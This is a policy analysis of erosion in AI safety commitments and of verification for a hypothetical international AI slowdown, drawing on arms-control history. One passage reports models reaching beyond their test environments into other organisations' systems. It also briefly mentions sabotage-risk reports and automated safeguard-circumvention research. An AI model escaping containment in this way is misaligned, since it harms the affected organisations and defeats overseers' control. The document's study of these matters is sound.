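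Defenders of Plan A can also reply that safety knowledge accumulates during a pause, partly because the extra chips can run safety research. Development that resumes faster might still be less dangerous if researchers understand how to control the systems. In Gan's model, which includes both effects, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. A two-year mutual pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though compute keeps growing. But the 7% figure assumes that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after the same pause is 79%. Both calculations also assume that the pause ends on schedule, while Davidson worries about one that collapses.

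The choice depends partly on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. Davidson grants that a faster race could hardly be worse if an ordinary one would almost certainly end in human extinction. But building the chips could create a new danger if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion. The choice also depends on how likely the agreement is to last. A 40% chance of collapse or serious erosion within ten years would be a strong reason to limit the chips available to a defector.

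A hardware limit would still loosen as software improved. Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales do now, and training efficiency triples each year. The largest breakout a country could attempt would then grow 7.5-fold a year, or about 420-fold in three years. Freezing the stock of chips would reduce the three-year growth to 27-fold, and X and Y would have to restrict research to reduce it further.

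## What has happened to the AI commitments made so far

No compute cap exists yet, so no government has had to maintain one as training methods improve. The closest direct evidence about a slowdown agreement comes from the promises that AI companies and governments have made since 2023. Most of these are voluntary, and others are domestic or, like the European Union's AI Act, regional. The same companies and governments would have to keep a slowdown agreement, so the promises are evidence of how they treat commitments, more than of how treaty law works.

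### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. For example, they promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

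Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

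| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-made images and sound | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and so passed automatically |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this would also have scored zero. The scoring was generous in other respects. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, a gap that illustrates hollow compliance.

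The study has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did or whether their conduct later got worse. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show what they did differently.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of them except xAI had also made commitments in 2023. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computer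 systems.

The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody was responsible for checking compliance. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The Seoul commitments

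The promises that came closest to a slowdown were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

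| When they first published a framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not by spring 2025 | The other eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI |

xAI's draft applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish the framework within three months but took about six.

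In late 2025, Lily Stelling and three colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve would still have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, although that was the most demanding part of their Seoul commitments.

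The eight companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, which is a case of non-enforcement. Many of the published frameworks showed hollow compliance, since a company could meet the deadline without committing to stop at any particular point.

### How Anthropic revised its framework

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes, some of which strengthened the policy and some of which weakened it.

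| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Better tracking of whether the company follows the policy | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public risk reports and safety goals, with some outside review | No promise to keep the company's own risks acceptable whatever its rivals do |
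| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's trustees can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |

Anthropic loosened some of its rules after having difficulty meeting them. Before version 2.0, it finished a round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between tests, saying this would avoid rushed work. The narrower security standard took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied it to a new model.

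The change in version 3.0 was much larger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

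This change meets most of the criteria for a harmful amendment. Anthropic freed itself from its own rule without evidence that the danger had fallen, and set no date for restoring the old promise. It did offer more disclosure as a partial replacement. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, considers the new reports valuable, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI prefers an honest policy to promises a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

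One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress by automating research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a document issued the day before said Anthropic's newest released model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

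For a developer at this threshold, Anthropic recommends security that would probably stop even the most capable states from stealing a model. Its own plan requires it to do ambitious research on such security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and publish risk reports, but not to stop if its security falls short of the recommendation. One of the plan's goals was to build an automated system that finds ways around the company's safeguards better than people in its public reward scheme do. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October, nearly three months early, though it judged the result itself.

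Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy did not require this. Such a pause does not stop a company from training models or using them internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down but calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Still, the company's conduct became more cautious in the same year that its written promise became weaker, a change that the policy's text alone would not show.

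Technological drift also affected the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier AI research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The threshold had not changed, but the models had become too capable for the old tests to show clearly whether they had crossed it. Anthropic responded by writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than its previous best, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

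### How OpenAI revised its framework

OpenAI made a similar allowance for competition ten months before Anthropic did. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), it would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework, choosing to address it through its terms of service instead.

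The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after safeguards, and now it rates the model's capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The exception for rivals does loosen the framework, though OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made under the exception and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

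In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. An independent commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed new provisions on models that pursue the wrong goals while the company uses them internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

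Both companies' exceptions fit poorly with the promise they made in Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did. No government has penalised either company for this, and the Seoul text provides no way to do so.

Some of these promises now have legal force. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet new requirements in California and the EU, though the company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The California law makes it riskier for a developer to ignore its own framework, but the developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage companies to weaken a promise openly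 instead of breaking it.

### The AI summits and safety institutes

Governments changed their priorities too. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 because of the dangers of frontier AI, but later hosts widened the agenda.

| Summit | Name | Main emphasis | Who supported the main statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, and the EU |
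| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Spreading AI's benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including all three |

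The New Delhi declaration had the most supporters and required very little of them. The Bletchley declaration had not required much either. Its signatories recognised the danger and promised to cooperate, but no government was obliged to restrict a developer, so later summits had little restraint to weaken. The shift is better described as governments losing interest in a possible agreement than as governments weakening an existing one.

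In Seoul, ministers said they would develop proposals on the thresholds at which frontier AI poses severe risks, in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement included no thresholds, and the governments that had promised to work on them faced no consequences.

The public bodies that test AI models also changed. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete. In December 2025 the international network of these bodies replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement,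 Evaluation and Science".

A name change doesn't prove that restraint has weakened, though the two can happen together. The British institute kept testing frontier models and started a large fund for alignment research. The American body kept testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements made in 2024. These agreements matter because OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies credited with sharing information with the government in Wang and colleagues' study. A better measure of erosion would be whether the testers still see models before release and whether a bad result ever delays a release. Access has been voluntary in both countries, so a developer could withdraw it without breaking a law.

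### The delays to the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but the EU postponed some of its most important duties days before they were due to start. The amending law, known as the digital omnibus on AI, was in force by 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for many "high-risk" systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
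| Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also narrowed or simplified some provisions and widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. But it made the law stricter in other ways. As the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it bans more kinds of AI and gives the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

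Supporters of the delay argued that companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the standards were late. According to Danish Standards in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the reasoning is that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Without them, a company might spend heavily on the wrong safeguards. But people affected by a hiring or credit system must wait up to 16 months longer for protection, and the omnibus gives them no equivalent safeguard in the meantime.

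The Commission first proposed that the duties should start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than certain fixed dates, as the law firm CMS describes in *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final law uses only the fixed dates. The duties can no longer start earlier, but a missing standard cannot delay them further unless legislators vote for another postponement.

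Frontier developers gained little from the omnibus. The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August 2026. The postponement is a harmful amendment because it removes protection without replacing it, though the harm is limited so far because the delay is for a fixed period. A second postponement in 2027 would be much more worrying, particularly if the standards were ready by then.

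### What the United States and China have agreed

The governments most likely to lead a slowdown agreement have promised each other very little about AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not agree on any way to check that the other was complying.

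During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), that agreement did not appear in any written statement, and neither side has explained how it would work.

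| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but no global rules that might constrain the technology | Safety coordination between the two countries, with AI kept under human control |

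The wording in September differed in more than the title. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers only to "AI". It describes talks to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a purpose that commits neither side to a result. It does not define an incident or require either government to report one.

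The November agreement covers more decisions than the 2024 statement, but it may require less. Someone who approves a list of targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. If Washington later said that the November agreement had replaced the 2024 statement, that could be a harmful reinterpretation, though there is no sign of this so far. Two governments that describe the same talks so differently would probably also disagree about what a phrase such as "training run" means unless they defined it in a signed text.

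### Which forms of erosion occurred

| Episode | Form of erosion |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Some hollow compliance, and non-enforcement where companies did not keep their promises |
| White House accord, 2026 | None yet, as it is only two months old |
| Seoul commitments by companies | Non-enforcement of the deadline, and hollow compliance in many frameworks |
| Anthropic's revisions | Harmful amendment, partly offset by more disclosure, and some technological drift |
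| OpenAI's revisions | Harmful amendment, partly offset by attention to new risks |
| AI summits | None for the declarations, but non-enforcement of the promise to propose thresholds |
| Safety institutes | None proven, although their priorities changed |
| EU AI Act | Harmful amendment, temporary and mostly outside frontier AI |
| US–China statements | None so far, because they require so little |

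These episodes are too few and too different to give a yearly rate of erosion. The text of a treaty would also probably loosen more slowly than the companies' policies did, because Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite their policies without asking anyone, whereas under the hypothetical agreement Y could not raise the cap unless X consented. But Y might fear, as the companies said they did, that a rival would not hold back. If Y could not amend the rule, it might cheat or withdraw instead.

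The companies' stated reasons also support a verified agreement over separate promises. Some of Anthropic's commitments are meant to bring it closer to its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Inspections could provide that confidence, but these commitments might then lapse if a rival restricted inspectors' access, even for innocent reasons.

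## Warning signs that came before erosion

New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, began to lose its monitoring in March 2020 for an innocent reason, the Covid-19 pandemic. The treaty's last six years are unusually well documented, so they are a good case for testing which warning signs observers could have recognised at the time.

### New START from 2020 to 2026

In a normal year, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times. The two sides exchanged figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems.

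Observers could infer little about either government's intentions from the pause in inspections, because both had agreed to it and the data exchanges and notifications continued. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed, which suggested at the time that the pause was not a sign of decline.

The commission last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States suspended separate talks that were meant to lead to a successor treaty. Although relations had worsened, both countries still exchanged data as usual that March and September and announced missile launches in advance, according to Wan's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research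 institute SIPRI.

The first strong sign came in August 2022. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal journal's account, reports that the United States announced an inspection and Russia responded by "temporarily" exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States denied this and argued that the exemption clause covered particular conditions at particular sites. Russia's complaint may have had some basis, but trouble traveling to America was a weak reason to exempt every Russian facility.

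The next data exchange contained another possible warning sign. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, up from 1,474 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The increase was legal, but it brought Russia within one warhead of the limit just as inspectors lost the ability to check the count.

The commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022 to discuss resuming inspections, but Russia postponed the meeting at the last minute. According to the Arms Control Association, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the decision had come from "the political level", and later said that the meeting had "just been canceled". Until then, the dispute could have been about travel arrangements, but now Russia was refusing even to discuss it.

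On 31 January 2023, the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to reschedule the meeting within 45 days. It did not find that Russia had broken the warhead limit, and it thought Russia had probably been below the limit at the end of 2022. A senior American official called both violations "easily remedied". In practical terms they were, but Russia had already linked arms control to American support for Ukraine.

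Three weeks later, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), he said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Those terms made clear that better travel arrangements would not restore the inspections. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications but promised to respect the limits on its forces and to keep announcing missile launches.

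American officials then became less sure that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. Their report on 2023 contained no finding of a material breach of the limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. A year later, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit.

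This uncertainty arose because the United States had lost access to some information. Satellites can observe missile silos and submarines, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Under the treaty, Russia had to declare how many warheads each missile at an inspected base carried. Inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, up to ten times a year. Notifications provided further clues, such as when a missile went into storage. The US State Department acknowledged that some uncertainty would have remained even with all this information.

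The United States and Russia had not negotiated a replacement for New START since 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) notes. This was a clearer warning sign than the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026, a date both governments had known for five years. *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* (Ifft, 2026) points to staff cuts and the loss of expertise in the American government as one explanation. Its introduction adds that one or both governments may not have wanted a new treaty, or that Washington may not have known what limits it wanted.

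In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the New START limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). After the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September 2026, the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

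The blanket exemption gave about six months' warning of the suspension, and the cancelled meeting gave about three. Both were signs that the United States would lose the means to find out whether Russia was exceeding the warhead limit, but they don't show whether it ever did.

### Candidate signs from the historical cases

The table lists possible signs from New START and the earlier case histories. The lead time is the gap between each sign and a later, clearer failure.

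| Sign | Where it appeared | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed inspections | INF Treaty, 2001 (on schedule) | 7 years to the first flight tests of the banned missile |
| | New START, 2020 | 3 years to the suspension |
| Late or thinner reports | WTO subsidy reports | Unclear, because the problem is chronic |
| | China's voluntary plutonium reports, missing from about 2018 | 3 years to the discovery of new missile silo fields |
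| Cancelled commission meetings | New START, November 2022 | 3 months to the suspension |
| Unfilled posts | WTO Appellate Body, from 2016 | 3 years until it could no longer hear appeals |
| Unpaid dues | WTO, American dues for 2024 and 2025 | None, because the Appellate Body had already stopped working |
| "Temporary" exemptions | Textile quotas, first renewed in 1962 | 12 years to their extension beyond cotton |
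| | New START, August 2022 | 6 months to the suspension |
| Disputes over definitions | ABM Treaty, 1985 | 17 years to the American withdrawal |
| | New START, before 2021 | More than 2 years to the suspension |
| Growth in unregulated substitutes | Cruisers in the 1920s, multiple warheads in the 1970s | None, because the growth was itself the erosion |
| Vaguer official findings | New START, 2023–2025 | None, because inspections had already stopped |

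Three of these signs gave no warning because they appeared during or after the damage. Others came so early that they are almost no help in predicting when a failure will happen. The dispute over the meaning of the ABM Treaty, for example, began 17 years before the treaty failed, and a government could not have kept its forces on alert for that long in response.

The dispute over definitions under New START also shows that the same warning sign can implicate either party. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the conversions (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The United States replied that it had exhibited the converted equipment and that Russian inspectors could examine it. An outsider who saw only the dispute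 could not tell whether the United States was practising hollow compliance or Russia was preparing an excuse for its own conduct.

### Why signs look clearer afterwards

Everyone who compiles such a table knows how the cases ended, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, the pause of March 2020 now looks like the first step towards the end of New START, although at the time it looked like a health precaution.

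A better test of a warning sign is whether it is rarer in agreements that survive. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also cut back their visits to chemical plants in 2020, then resumed them as travel became easier. Russia was already disputing the American conversions when the two governments extended New START in 2021. According to Ifft, Russia had at one point made resolving the dispute a condition of the extension, then dropped the demand. An agreement can survive even an open violation. The Soviet Union demolished its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the ABM Treaty lasted another decade.

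The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is before erosion than in healthy agreements:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of eroding agreements with the sign ÷ share of healthy agreements with it)

Suppose X thinks there is a 10% chance that its agreement with Y will erode seriously within two years. The frequencies in this example are invented, because nobody has counted the real ones.

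| Sign | Eroding agreements with it | Healthy agreements with it | X's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over definitions | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| Refusal of all inspections | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The dispute occurs before most failures, but it barely changes X's estimate because healthy agreements have disputes too. Most failures happen without the refusal, but when it does occur, it changes the estimate far more.

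Counting signs can also mislead X when the signs share a cause. Suppose each of three signs is three times as likely to appear if erosion is coming as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, seeing all three would raise X's estimate of the chance of erosion from 10% to 75%. If they have the same cause, they might count as only one sign and raise it to about 25%. Under New START, the blanket exemption, the cancelled meeting and the suspension all followed the breakdown in relations over Ukraine, so they were partly the same evidence. X would learn more from one new sign with a different cause, such as an unexplained shipment of chips.

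### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

A serious violation can also occur without any of the usual signs. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, accounted for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

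The routine was misleading because the agency mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. Its members responded by strengthening the system. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state declares much more of its nuclear activity, including the manufacture of centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that may contain traces of secret work. More than 140 states have since brought such a protocol into force.

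This recovery was easier because Iraq had lost a war and could not block the reforms, and most other members had no secret programme to protect. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran began applying one under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. That year the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iran could have built more centrifuges than the agency had seen installed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

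Iraq's case suggests that X should judge its inspections partly by what they could find. Twelve punctual visits a year to declared data centres would have little chance of exposing a secret one. X could test the system by having one of its own teams hide a small cluster of chips and checking whether its inspectors found it. If they missed it, that would be a warning sign even if Y had done nothing wrong.

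### Measurable signs for an AI agreement

X and Y could track five measures from the first day of the hypothetical agreement.

| Measure | Innocent explanation | Who could collect the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips sold to a country that nobody can locate | Breakage, resale, or use in data centres too small to declare | The joint commission, from chipmakers' and customs records | Indirect, from nuclear and ozone agreements |
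| Days from an inspection request to entry | Visas, illness, or protection of trade secrets | Each side's inspectors | Strongest for total refusal, weaker for delay |
| Share of training runs at 90–100% of the cap | Developers use their full allowance | The commission, from training logs | Mostly conjecture |
| Share of computing done under exemptions | Real growth in medical research | The commission | Mixed, from trade agreements |
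| Months from a finding to a response | Private talks, or checks on the evidence | The commission, or researchers using public records | Some, from arms control |

**Unexplained chips.** Suppose chipmakers' records show that Y has bought two million H100 chips. Y's register lists 1.9 million, and Y can prove that it scrapped 40,000. The other 60,000 are 3% of the total, but if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a run at four times the cap in about 19 days. They could also be spread across 60 data centres of 1,000 chips each, and Y does not have to declare data centres of that size. The commission could ask Y for a voluntary list of those sites and check a random sample.

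Discrepancies like these have exposed violations before. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Scientists later traced unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, mainly to eastern China. No one has tested the method on AI chips under an agreement, and smuggled chips may never appear in the sales records.

**Delays to inspections.** An illegal run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 12 days. If the typical wait for access grew from five days to twenty, Y could finish the run and remove some of the evidence before inspectors arrived. The New START case supports treating a refusal that covers every site as a serious sign. A delay at one site means less, and even repeated obstruction can be innocent, as it was in Iraq after 1991. X should record the reason Y gives for each delay and check whether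 the delay ends when that reason no longer applies. Russia's stated reason for its exemption, a travel problem, failed a similar test because Russia also refused to attend the meeting that could have solved it.

**Runs just under the cap** are easy to count but hard to interpret, because the cap may become the standard size for a run, as the 10,000-ton limit did for interwar cruisers. Runs near the cap would be more suspicious if several of them trained versions of the same model. They would also require more precise monitoring. The US State Department gave Russia's closeness to the limit as one reason it could not confirm compliance. An inspector who can measure a run only to within 20% cannot confirm that a run reported at 97% of the cap was under it.

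**The scope of exemptions** is a better warning sign than their number. Ten exemptions that together cover 1% of computing would matter less than one that covers 15%. GATT survived more than a hundred waivers, but the textile exemption did more damage because it kept spreading to new products. The commission should therefore track how much computing takes place under exemptions and whether each renewal covers more activities than the last.

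**Time to respond.** After publicly accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, the United States took 41 months to announce economic measures. Under New START, it took about two months to say that it would withhold its own data. The faster response did not bring Russia back into compliance. A long delay may therefore be a sign of non-enforcement, but a short one does not prove that enforcement works. Counting from the public accusation also misses violations that a government knows about but never reports. X could keep a confidential record of the dates on which its analysts first raised each concern, and give its legislature the average delay.

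Any threshold for alarm on these measures is conjecture. X and Y could reduce hindsight bias by setting the thresholds at signing and publishing the figures every quarter, even when nothing happened. Y could use the agreement's consensus rule to stop the commission from publishing, so each side should keep the right to release its own figures. Researchers could start sooner by collecting similar records from existing agreements, both those that failed and those that lasted.

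None of the five measures would detect technological drift, because better training methods can weaken the cap even when every chip is accounted for and every inspection starts on time. To detect it, the commission would need to give the best model trained within the cap the same tests each year. It would also need harder tests in reserve, since models can become too capable for the old ones to measure, as Anthropic's did.

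## Designs for inspection and automatic penalties

Warning signs help X only if its inspectors can collect them and X acts on the findings. Researchers have proposed better ways to inspect, and penalties that follow a finding without a new political decision. Some would build the limits into the chips or the AI systems themselves.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, an American research organisation, is the most detailed survey of inspection methods. Inspectors must check declared computing and look for undeclared computing, and a violator will exploit whichever task they do worse. If inspectors would expose a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a careful violator would hide a data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

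Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover both tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Serious security flaws, and existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
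| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard chips are working, and trusted computers repeat random pieces of the declared work | Would fit existing chips, but the methods are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations privately | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

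Suppose each layer had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation. The six layers would then expose it 88% of the time, and the three that rely on people 66% of the time. But those three could easily fail together if Y used a small, loyal team and watched it closely. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 people and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254, so a secret frontier project would once have involved hundreds of possible informants. That number will fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

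The technical layers depend less on loyalty, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million flawed H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors avoid that expense, but they measure chips from the outside, so a small violation can fall within their margin of error. As training methods improve, a developer can do more with the computing that sensors miss.

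These layers mainly protect against hollow compliance, because they test whether a training log is true. A limit on the number of chips each country owns would need fewer layers, since inspectors would have to find undeclared chips but would not need to check what declared chips were computing.

### Inspectors who live with the developers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and records of computing jobs but not change them. They could also question employees and walk through data centres. Companies already keep most of these records, so the plan needs no new technology.

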